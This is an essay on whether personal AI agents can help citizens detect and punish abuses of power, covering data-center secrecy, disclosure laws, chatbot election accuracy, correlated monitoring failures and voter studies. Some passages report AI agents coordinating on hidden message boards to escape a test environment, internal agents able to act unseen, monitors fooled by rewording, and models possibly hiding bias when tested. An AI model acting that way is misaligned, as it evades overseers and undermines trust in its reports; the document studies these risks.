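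Some of the facts are still secret. In August 2026, Louisiana's utility regulators rejected a judge's recommendation that Meta disclose how many jobs its data center would create and how much electricity it would use, according to Capital B's *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S.* (2026). One commissioner argued that disclosure would discourage businesses from coming to the state. The only commissioner who voted against secrecy replied that residents could end up paying for power plants that Meta didn't need. About 25 states don't reveal which companies receive incentives for data centers or how much they are worth. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements are common in negotiations between the companies and local officials.

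The public learned about the Louisiana project, one of the largest construction projects in the country, only when it was too late to influence the main terms. The case is more useful as evidence about this delay than as an example of a power grab, because elected officials approved the project and a generous deal for a company does not free anyone from constitutional limits.

Governments can hide much more about how they use AI than about where companies build it. The most dangerous uses are likely to be in the military, intelligence and law enforcement, where much of the work is already secret. According to Forethought, government contracts often require "zero data retention", which means that the AI supplier keeps no record of what officials ask its model or how the model answers. This prevents a private company from storing military secrets, but the supplier may then be unable to tell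 whether the police are using its model to solve burglaries or to compile a list of the president's critics. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to find out.

In the example of the president who takes control of the police's AI systems, the supplier would presumably know the terms of its contract. But if the contract looked normal and the abuse began later, the supplier might not know about the abuse.

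### Fewer people who know

Much of what the public learns about powerful institutions comes from people inside them. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, points out in his talk *Closing the Democratic Loop* (Bakker, 2026) that accountability has partly depended on important decisions passing through people. Employees can object, leak information or testify in court, and they leave emails and documents that investigators can demand. When AI agents do the work, the evidence is instead in logs of the agents' actions and of each request to an AI model. Bakker expects this to happen early at AI companies, since they are likely to automate much of their own work first.

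A simple calculation shows how much the number of witnesses matters. Suppose n people know about an abuse and each has a probability p of exposing it. If they decide independently, then

chance that somebody exposes it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 people know about a power grab and each has an independent 2% chance of talking, the chance of exposure is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, it falls to about 10%. A careful leader would also choose those five for their loyalty, and if that lowered each person's chance of talking to 0.5%, the chance of exposure would be about 2.5%.

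People influence each other's decisions about whether to speak up. An employee may do so because a colleague already has, or keep quiet because everyone else seems comfortable. The chance that someone speaks up could therefore be higher or lower than if people decided independently, but a smaller group still has fewer potential witnesses. The people AI replaces might also have refused to take part.

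Logs could partly make up for the loss, because they may be more complete than anyone's memory. AI agents automatically record much of their work, whereas a human official can hold an incriminating conversation in a corridor. Forethought therefore thinks AI could in principle be easier to audit than people. But the organization that runs the agents usually controls the logs. An employee can tell a journalist what she knows without her employer's permission, but outsiders can read a log only if the organization hands it over, a court forces it to, or somebody leaks it. If only the five loyal people have access to the logs, outsiders may learn nothing from them, however complete they are.

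An organization may not notice what is in its own logs. Platformer reported that some OpenAI agents used secret message boards for months and coordinated there to break out of a test environment. OpenAI found and deleted the boards, but the agents set them up again. Logs can replace a human witness only if a person or an automated system reads and understands them.

### What is hard to hide

Building the most powerful AI in secret would be hard, because it takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity and money. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Few organizations can afford that, so outsiders at least know which ones to watch.

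Electricity is particularly hard to obtain quietly. Louisiana's main utility, Entergy, needed regulators to approve three gas-fired plants for Meta's data center. Their combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts equals about a fifth of the company's existing supply in the state, according to the Mississippi Free Press. The case gave consumer advocates a chance to object and led Entergy to strengthen protections against higher household bills, although nondisclosure agreements still hid how much Meta would pay.

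Companies also leave traces in paperwork. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* connected an unnamed developer to Meta partly through corporate filings. The reporters also noticed that the project's nondisclosure agreement appeared almost identical to one from another Ohio town. AI can easily do the tedious work of comparing thousands of public documents this way, so individuals or journalists who use it could make such secrecy much harder to maintain.

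However, these traces reveal capacity better than intentions. A satellite photograph can show a data center covering several square miles, but not who instructs the AI inside it or what they ask it to do. An official who misuses AI that the government already owns doesn't have to build anything. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to remove the need for a large staff, which is an obstacle to a power grab and might otherwise expose one.

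Disclosure rules have become stronger since 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote that no rule required companies to reveal the capabilities of models they used only internally. A California law, SB 53, now requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public has no right to see these summaries. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

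*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting AI companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the means to check what the companies say. So far, the law does more to make companies disclose information than to verify it. As of mid-November 2026, California did not require any AI company to have an outside audit. A separate law creates a system of voluntary audits, and another will require auditors to register from 2029. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks. That same month, Britain was relying on voluntary commitments from companies, and the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the government whether those commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

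Independent reporting has improved too. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. One of the main conclusions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without any human knowing. Outsiders could not have established this from released models alone.

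Most of this disclosure concerns accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI, and much less concerns who gains power from AI that works as intended. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a president quietly gained control of the police's AI systems without causing harm on that scale, the company that supplied them might have nothing to report.

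## Can citizens trust their personal AI to watch on their behalf?

A citizen who lets an AI agent watch the government for her doesn't have to read the records herself, but she has to decide whether to believe the agent. It could get the facts wrong, or serve its maker's interests instead of hers. And if millions of agents run on the same few models, they could all be wrong at once.

### How often are the answers wrong?

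The 2026 midterm elections were a good test of AI accuracy because election officials publish the correct answers to questions about voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries, that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. The researchers entered common Google searches about voting and about 63 close races into each product word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

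The quality of an answer depended more on the product than on the question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The products also did worse in Spanish, giving no usable answer to 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue's article on chatbots as political advisers includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tested two of its models on more than 600 midterm questions and found that one searched the web for 92% of the questions and the other for 95%.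 Searching makes an outdated answer less likely, but the model can still find an unreliable page.

In another test, reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Many errors came from websites that themselves appeared to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these did not prevent significant errors. OpenAI announced only on October 20, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that official voting data was live in ChatGPT, so some of the errors may predate that change.

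Estimates of chatbots' accuracy vary a great deal with the questions and with what counts as a mistake. In May, a study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that critics should also consider the alternative, because few voters will spend hours researching their choices at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he thinks chatbots are becoming more accurate.

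An agent that watches the government would avoid some of these errors. A chatbot answering a question about a deadline has to pick the right page out of many, whereas an agent monitoring police contracts could read the contracts themselves. But whether a clause gives the president improper control over the police is partly a matter of judgment, unlike the date of a voting deadline. The chance of error also grows with the number of answers needed. If each answer has a 13.9% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, someone who needs five answers to check an accusation has a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

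### Who supplies the agent's information?

An agent can also mislead its user by relying too heavily on whoever makes the most material available. The clearest example is in Miyazaki and Hall's (2026) *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party*, which found that AI models steered left-wing Japanese voters to that party. During the general election of early 2026, they asked five models which party an invented voter should support and collected 36,300 responses. The voters' profiles varied in gender and region, and most included one political view.

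Telling a model that the voter opposed amending the constitution raised the chance that it would recommend the Communists by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties held equally left-leaning positions on that issue but did not benefit in the same way. The models rarely recommended the Communists when the profile included no political view, so a general bias to the left does not explain the result alone.

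Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models could read. Major Japanese news organizations block AI companies' software from collecting their articles, while the Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open. According to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, the newspaper looks much like any other daily and covers parliament and defense policy, and the models often classified it as independent journalism. The researchers inferred this explanation partly from the pages the models cited, and did not test what would happen if the major news organizations opened their archives. More capable models did not solve the problem, since four of the strongest available in March 2026 showed the same pattern.

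A government could exploit this weakness without tampering with anyone's agent. It could publish thousands of free, well-organized pages arguing that the president needs direct control of the police's AI systems, while the newspapers that investigated the contract kept their articles behind paywalls. Agents that relied on open pages would then repeat the government's account to citizens who had asked for an independent one.

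People may also depend on AI most where they have the least other information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in low-profile contests, such as elections for judges, than in prominent ones. Such requests are still rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that they made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude a few weeks before the election.

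### Teaching and persuading

Despite their errors, chatbots can teach people about politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues ran experiments in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

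Chatbots can also change people's opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

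Developers can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions up to 27%. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked, while tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

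These effects would probably be smaller in ordinary life, where people aren't recruited to discuss politics with an AI. If people do change their minds when they hear many relevant facts, Caplan's irrational voters may be easier to reach than his theory suggests, and an honest agent might convince some of the president's supporters that he has gone too far. But a dishonest agent could reassure his opponents, and a user who relies on her agent because she has no time to check the facts would struggle to tell whether it was honest.

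### Delegates that drift and can be fooled

Accuracy isn't enough if the agent stops pursuing what its user wants. Hall's essay for Free Systems raised three possible causes of this: drift, manipulation and company ownership.

Watching a government is repetitive work, and repetitive work made Hall's agents more likely to express Marxist grievances. Hall explains in an interview with Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that the agents also wrote notes for their successors, and the new attitudes carried over. An agent that runs for years might therefore accumulate opinions that its user never had. But Hall's team measured the attitudes that agents expressed, and he says that researchers still need to find out whether changes in them affect the agents' work.

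Agents may also misunderstand their users from the start. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which about 30 students each told an AI agent about their views, and the agent then voted on ten shareholder proposals. The agents matched the votes the students had already recorded 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes, after their students had asked for difficult questions or debated with them. In a later exercise, one agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. The students also weren't always sure what they thought, which a better model can't fix.

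Hall's second problem is more serious for public vigilance, because people who abuse power will try to fool the agents watching them. Rewording was enough to flip his AI adviser's recommendations, so an official who wants to hide something in a contract can buy the same personal AI that citizens use, show it a draft and keep rewording the draft until it raises no alarm. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one of 20 versions does so is

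1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Giving everyone the same capable watcher therefore also lets wrongdoers practice evading it. One defense is to add watchers whose models the official can't test. Another is to reread old contracts whenever a better model comes out, although by then the president may already have used the powers he obtained.

### A complaint against the agent's maker

The third problem is ownership. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against the company that builds its model. Suppose she believes the company misled the public about the safety of its products and wants the agent to collect the evidence and send it to her state's attorney general.

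If the agent refused to help a user complain about the company that made it, she would at least know and could use a competitor's agent. A weak complaint would be harder to notice. The agent could omit the best evidence, cite the wrong law or persuade her that a message to customer service would be more effective. Nobody at the company would have to order this. A model might learn to produce weaker complaints about its maker because its training material describes the company favorably, or because its developers trained it to avoid accusing businesses of wrongdoing and tested it mostly on complaints about their own company. The company could also change the agent's behavior at any time, including after the complaint became public.

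A citizen can't tell from one complaint whether her AI agent favors its maker, because she doesn't know how strong a complaint it would have written against another company. A consumer group could find out by giving the agent the same facts many times and changing only the company's name. If the agent included the strongest evidence in 90 of 100 complaints about competitors but only 70 of 100 about its maker, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The test could still miss favoritism if the model detected the test and favored its maker less than usual.

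Hall wants guarantees that users can verify. He suggests something close to a fiduciary obligation, the legal duty that requires a lawyer to act in her client's interest, supported by technology that makes violations detectable. The legal part seems feasible, since lawyers and trustees already have such duties. The technical part is harder, because although hardware can certify which program produced a record, which would stop a company from secretly swapping one model for another, it can't certify that the approved model has no bias toward its maker.

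Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, thinks ownership undermines the idea of spreading power through personal AI. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), he argues that personalization can create "an illusion of decentralization". People feel they have gained power because the agent follows their instructions, but a few companies still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He also objects to Zuckerberg's proposal to sell computing power by auction, because auctions favor whoever can pay the most.

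Zuckerberg's vision includes a private mode, open models and competition between labs, each of which answers part of this objection. If a private mode keeps the company from reading what a user tells her agent, the company can't easily find out that she is preparing a complaint. But a private mode doesn't remove the model's biases.

Open models, which people can download and run themselves, are a better answer, because the developer can't alter a copy that someone else is running. But most citizens don't have the hardware or expertise to run a capable one, so they would depend on another organization to run it for them. Someone must also keep releasing open models, and the strongest ones have generally been some months behind the best models that companies keep to themselves.

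Competition helps most when the companies have different interests. One company's agent has no obvious reason to protect another company, so the citizen could use a competitor's agent to write her complaint. She would have more trouble campaigning for a law that every AI company opposed. Competition is also little help if a government puts pressure on all the companies at once.

Brandtzaeg is therefore right that giving people agents does not by itself give them control over those agents. His objection is weaker if several companies compete and good open models are available than if everybody uses Meta's AI.

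### Unequal agents

Even loyal agents would not make citizens equal to the institutions they watch. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. These differences compound, so someone with thousands of excellent agents has a much larger advantage over someone with one mediocre agent than either number or quality alone would give them. Two people with identical agents may also get very different results if only one knows what to ask for.

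Quantity could be especially important for monitoring. Suppose a citizen's subscription lets her agent read 500 government documents a month, while a ministry uses its own agents to publish 50,000. Her agent can read only 1% of them, however intelligent it is. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could similarly use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. They also describe a "pay-to-perform" market, in which customers who pay more get agents that reason better and respond faster.

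The largest gap in quality may be between the models AI companies sell and the stronger ones they use internally, which citizens can't buy. If an internal model drafts a contract so that a dangerous clause looks routine, citizens' agents may not be good enough to detect the danger. Citizens may not realize that their agents were outmatched, either. Free Systems cites research on negotiations between AI agents in which users with smaller models ended up systematically worse off and often didn't notice.

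This gap won't always matter. Sharp and colleagues point out that a better model may add little on many tasks, and that falling costs could give everyone an agent that is good enough. Almost any current model could notice a plainly worded contract clause that makes the police's AI systems answer to the president's office. A stronger model has a bigger advantage when someone is trying to hide the evidence.

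### Millions of agents, a few models

Proponents of personal AI can reply that no single agent has to be very good, because a country would have millions of them. If ten agents each miss 20% of abuses, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given abuse is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Agents that run on the same model do not make independent mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, analyze this problem with a method that engineers use for backup systems. An aircraft with two engines is much safer than one with a single engine, but not if contaminated fuel stops both. Let g be the probability that a shared fault makes every watcher miss an abuse. When there is no shared fault, each watcher misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k watchers miss it is then

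g + (1 − g) × q^k

As k grows, the second part shrinks toward zero, but g stays the same. If a shared fault causes all the watchers to miss an abuse 6% of the time, adding more watchers cannot bring the chance of a miss below 6%. In the table below, each watcher misses 20% of abuses in both cases. In the last column, 6 percentage points of that come from a shared fault, which makes q about 15%.

| Number of watchers | Chance that all miss the abuse, independent mistakes | Chance that all miss the abuse, 6% shared fault |
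|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 6.0% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 6.0% |

After the third watcher, more copies add almost no protection, but a different kind of watcher helps a lot. If a lawyer who misses 20% of abuses, independently of the AI, also examines the contract, the chance that everyone misses the abuse falls from 6% to 1.2%, a larger drop than another million copies would produce.

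Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions that n watchers provide is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes. Nine judges worth two votes implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a million watchers would be worth about 2.3 independent ones. The judges were rating AI-written text rather than looking for abuses, so the figure for public vigilance could be quite different.

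Even watchers that have nothing in common tend to miss the same difficult cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a well-known experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend adding a simple program that follows fixed rules, rather than just more AI models. Such a program could, for instance, flag every police contract that changes who may give orders, however innocent the stated reason. It would be hard to prevent the alarm by persuasion, but the program would catch only what its programmers had thought of.

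Citizens' agents could also share a fault with the system they are watching. If the police's AI overlooks an illegal instruction because of a flaw in its model, agents that use the same model may well overlook it too. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that audits an AI system using a model from the same family catches and reports as little as 8.9% of certain faults that the system itself missed. A firm with different technology and tamper-proof records catches at least 77%. These figures are based on assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate why an auditor with no financial ties to a company may still be a poor check on it.

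The paper grades an audit by the weakest of three things: who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. A citizen's agent could do badly on all three if the company that supplies the police system also built the agent, the two use the same model, and the police provide the records.

A company could also introduce a shared fault deliberately, changing millions of agents with one software update to hide its own power grab or because it gave in to a president who wanted help with his. To deceive a million human watchers, it would have to fool or intimidate them one by one.

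Shared mistakes can produce false alarms as well as silence. If a popular model misreads a harmless contract, a million people may hear from their agents on the same morning that the president is seizing power. Their friends and colleagues will have received the same warning, so it will seem independently confirmed. Conversely, if only an unpopular model detects a real abuse, its users will raise the alarm, but most other people will ask their own agents and be told that nothing is wrong.

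## Do voters punish abuses of power that they know about?

Suppose citizens' agents find the contract that gives the president personal control of the police's AI systems, and most people believe the warning. The president still loses nothing unless somebody punishes him. In a democracy, the most obvious way to do that is to vote against him or his party. Researchers have tested whether voters do this by comparing similar people or places that differed in what voters could have known before an election. Some of these studies found that voters punished politicians severely, while others found that they didn't punish them at all.

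### Corrupt mayors in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government published a summary of the findings. In one town, the mayor's administration had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

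Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to study the local elections of October 2004. The lottery determined which towns the government audited before the election and which it audited afterward. Ferraz and Finan compared 205 first-term mayors whose audits came out before the vote with 168 whose audits came out after it. The audits showed how corrupt each mayor was, so they could compare equally corrupt mayors who differed only in whether voters had a chance to find out. Comparing corrupt mayors with honest ones would have been misleading, because a mayor who steals may also be unusually good at winning elections.

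On average, an audit before the election made a mayor 3.6 percentage points less likely to be reelected, a difference that could have been due to chance. The effect depended on what the auditors found. Mayors typically had about a 40% chance of reelection, which fell by seven points if the auditors found two violations and by almost 14 if they found three. If they found no corruption and the town had a local radio station, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points. Voters had apparently assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt, so they punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they had assumed and rewarded the honest ones.

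Voters also punished mayors more harshly in towns with local radio. In towns with one station, two violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points. The lottery didn't decide which towns had radio stations, so other differences between towns could explain part of this effect. But the result remained when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population and political competition.

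These results are encouraging for public vigilance, but they also show how cynicism can protect people who abuse power. If citizens already believe every president misuses the police, proof that the current one does may not change many votes.

### Newspapers and members of Congress

Some politicians behave better because they expect voters to find out what they do, and a study that looked only at election results would miss this. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) measured what American representatives did when newspapers covered them more. It is the research behind Hall's hopes for AI as a source of information.

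Newspapers write more about interesting politicians, and people who care about politics read more news, so Snyder and Strömberg needed differences in coverage that had nothing to do with either. They found them by comparing where newspapers' readers live with the boundaries of congressional districts. A newspaper covers a representative more if a larger share of its readers live in her district. In northwestern Missouri, 93% of the St. Joseph newspaper's readers lived in the local congressional district, but only 18% of *The Kansas City Star*'s readers did. People at the southern end of the district mostly read the *Star*, so they could expect less news about the same representative. States also redraw their districts every ten years, which changes how well a county's newspapers cover its representative even if people keep reading the same ones.

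A newspaper whose readers all lived in one congressional district printed about 50 more articles a year about that district's representative than a newspaper with almost no readers there. Voters in areas where newspaper readership best matched the district were about 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a House candidate than voters where it matched worst. They were no better at naming their senators, which suggests that they weren't simply more interested in politics. Their representatives testified at congressional hearings about 46% more often, usually to seek money for the district. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was also about a quarter smaller in these areas.

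So attention can change what politicians do without anyone losing an election. But these representatives were mostly responding to what their own voters wanted, such as a new port or a more moderate voting record. A member who works hard to please her district may still ignore the president's contract, especially if he is popular there. More coverage also increased support for incumbents, so its main effect wasn't to remove bad ones.

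### Six experiments that found no effect

If information helps voters hold politicians to account, giving them more of it before an election should change some votes. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this idea, a project called Metaketa I. Separate teams planned seven field experiments together and committed to publishing the combined result whatever it was, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. They completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

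Within two months of an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about the politicians in office, using flyers, text messages or videos. The information covered municipal corruption in Mexico and how actively legislators took part in parliament in Benin. It also compared each politician with others so that voters could judge the politician's performance. In most of the experiments, the researchers first asked voters what they already believed, so the researchers could tell whether the information would be good or bad news.

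Voters' beliefs about politicians' performance were almost unrelated to the facts, so they had much to learn. Yet across 24,007 observations, the estimated effect of bad news was a 0.4 percentage point increase in support for the incumbent, with an uncertainty range from a 2.8-point loss to a 3.5-point gain. Good news had no clear effect either. The experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected a change in about five votes out of every 100. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but one big enough to decide a very close election is still possible.

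Dunning and colleagues found that the information didn't change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. This is a problem for Hall's proposal, because his automated delegate would send voters much the same kind of private message, comparing their representative with others. But an AI agent could answer voters' questions and explain why the facts matter to them, which a flyer can't do. In Benin, the researchers got better results when they also explained why a legislator's work in parliament was important and spread the information across more villages.

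### Party loyalty

Voters can also believe that a politician has done something undemocratic and support him anyway. In *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020), 1,691 Americans made 21,604 choices between invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age and other characteristics. In some choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party or wanting the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

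This experiment is unusually good at separating whether voters know about an abuse from whether they punish it. Participants did not have to discover the undemocratic position themselves, because the description of each candidate included it. One to three weeks earlier, the same people had judged whether various practices were democratic, and the vast majority had recognized the ones used in the experiment as undemocratic.

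Taking such a position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. But many of the invented candidates had combinations of party and policies that are rare in real elections. When Graham and Svolik looked only at realistic contests, the loss was 3.5 percentage points. In contests between the parties, 63.1% of people chose their own party's candidate when both candidates respected democracy, and 54.8% did when their own candidate did not, a loss of only about 13% of the candidate's supporters. Voters punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for undermining democracy.

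Even a small loss of votes can decide a close election. A loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won 52% to 48%, but not one who would have won 55% to 45%. Strong partisans were the least willing to punish their own side, so the loss is probably smaller in places where one party dominates. A president's allies in safe seats are therefore unlikely to lose them because voters dislike what he has done to the police.

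More recent experiments found similar results for voting but suggest that people also express disapproval in other ways. In *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, Aarslew (2026) told some Americans that their own party had won a fictional election through misinformation or mail-in ballot fraud. This raised the share who would vote for the other party by only 6.4 percentage points, but lowered their attachment to their own party by 28 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, described by the University at Buffalo, about three-quarters of each party's voters still preferred their own candidate when they knew for certain that he had sought help from a foreign country.

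Party loyalty may not fully explain why voters tolerate abuses. Springer Nature Communities' *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* reports evidence that they do so partly because they expect their opponents to undermine democracy first. A president's supporters might therefore think he needs to control the police because the opposition otherwise would. People also disagree about what democracy means, and PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes research in Poland on whether this affects which violations they punish. If voters trust it, AI might ease their fear of their opponents by showing them what those opponents really believe.

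### Waiting for a pattern

Graham and Svolik asked people to judge a candidate once, from one statement. Real power grabs often happen in steps, and a reasonable voter might want to see more than one before she abandons a politician she otherwise likes. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025), 4,234 Americans read about an imaginary governor who took six actions, three months apart. For most participants, the governor belonged to their own party, and he shared their views on taxes, immigration and other issues. After each action, participants said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election, which some states allow before a governor's term ends.

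Most people who read about a politician's series of undemocratic actions eventually voted to remove him. They turned against him sooner if he began with his worst abuse, a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission, than if he began with a mild one and built up to it. Mixing mild and severe abuses seemed to protect him about as well as starting with mild ones. This suggests that a gradual power grab is harder to notice early. An AI agent that reminds its user of the five previous abuses may help her see that the sixth is part of a pattern.

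Yeung's voters also had an easier choice than Graham and Svolik's, because they could remove the governor without voting for the other party. They read neutral descriptions of his actions, without the excuses a real governor would offer, and those actions never affected the recall itself. Only 19 states allow voters to recall state officials, and voters cannot recall a US president.

### Why the results differ

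These studies disagree less than they appear to. The Brazilian audits, like the Metaketa experiments, had no clear effect on average, and they most hurt mayors who had broken the rules several times. But the Metaketa researchers also tested whether information mattered more when it was further from what voters expected, and found no sign that it did. So something other than surprise must explain why the audits hurt corrupt mayors when flyers and text messages did not.

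One likely reason is that the audits were public. A private text message doesn't create common knowledge, and the politician's opponent may never hear about it. In Brazil, radio hosts could discuss an audit with the whole town, and challengers used the reports in their campaigns. In Viçosa, one challenger showed the report on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor by 200 votes. Three of the Metaketa teams also gave people information in public. Good news then increased support for incumbents, mostly because of a large effect in one country, but bad news still had no clear effect. Publicity may not be enough without an opponent who keeps repeating the bad news. Personal AI agents might therefore achieve more by giving journalists and challengers something to publish than by sending each user a private warning.

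Voters can only punish abuses they know about when they vote, so timing matters. On the eve of a 2017 election for Montana's seat in the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail. Graham and Svolik compared the change in their support for Republicans since 2016 with the change among people who voted the next day. Voters in moderate areas punished Gianforte, but those in heavily partisan areas did not, and he won by about six points. Using AI to discover an abuse a month earlier could therefore matter if an election falls within that month. It would matter less against a president in his last permitted term, who can't lose another election, although his party can.

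The source of the information seems to matter little. In the Metaketa experiments, people who found the source credible did not respond more strongly. Aarslew attributed the same story about unfairly drawn districts to either Fox News or MSNBC, and partisans took it only slightly more seriously when it was attributed to the channel that favored their own side. A warning from a user's own agent might have more effect than one from either channel, but these experiments didn't test that.

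Voters also need an acceptable alternative. Some of the president's supporters might replace him with another member of his party, but not with an opponent who would raise their taxes. Party primaries offer that choice, and Graham and Svolik found that voters punished undemocratic candidates somewhat more when both candidates came from the same party. But Democrats are the most eager to punish a Republican, and most states do not allow them to vote in a Republican primary.

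An alternative must also have a chance of winning. During Peru's 2026 elections, logistical failures delayed voting at 13 locations in Lima, so about 55,000 registered voters could see early results before they voted. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) uses this delay to study how voters respond to news about who can still win. In its model, a candidate gains support when her chances appear to improve. If several challengers oppose a president, voters who all want him gone could still lose by splitting their votes. Personal AI could help them find the strongest challenger, provided that millions of agents give compatible advice.

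Voters sometimes punish abuses of power, but late. Yeung points out that Poles reelected President Andrzej Duda in 2020, after years in which his allies had weakened democratic institutions, and then voted the governing party out of power in the next parliamentary election with record turnout. In Turkey, voters punished the governing party in Istanbul in 2019 but did not remove President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan when they later had the chance. The Polish case shows that voters who don't punish an abuse at one election may still do so at a later one, as long as elections stay fair enough.

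### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the country's first national elections in which AI was a prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

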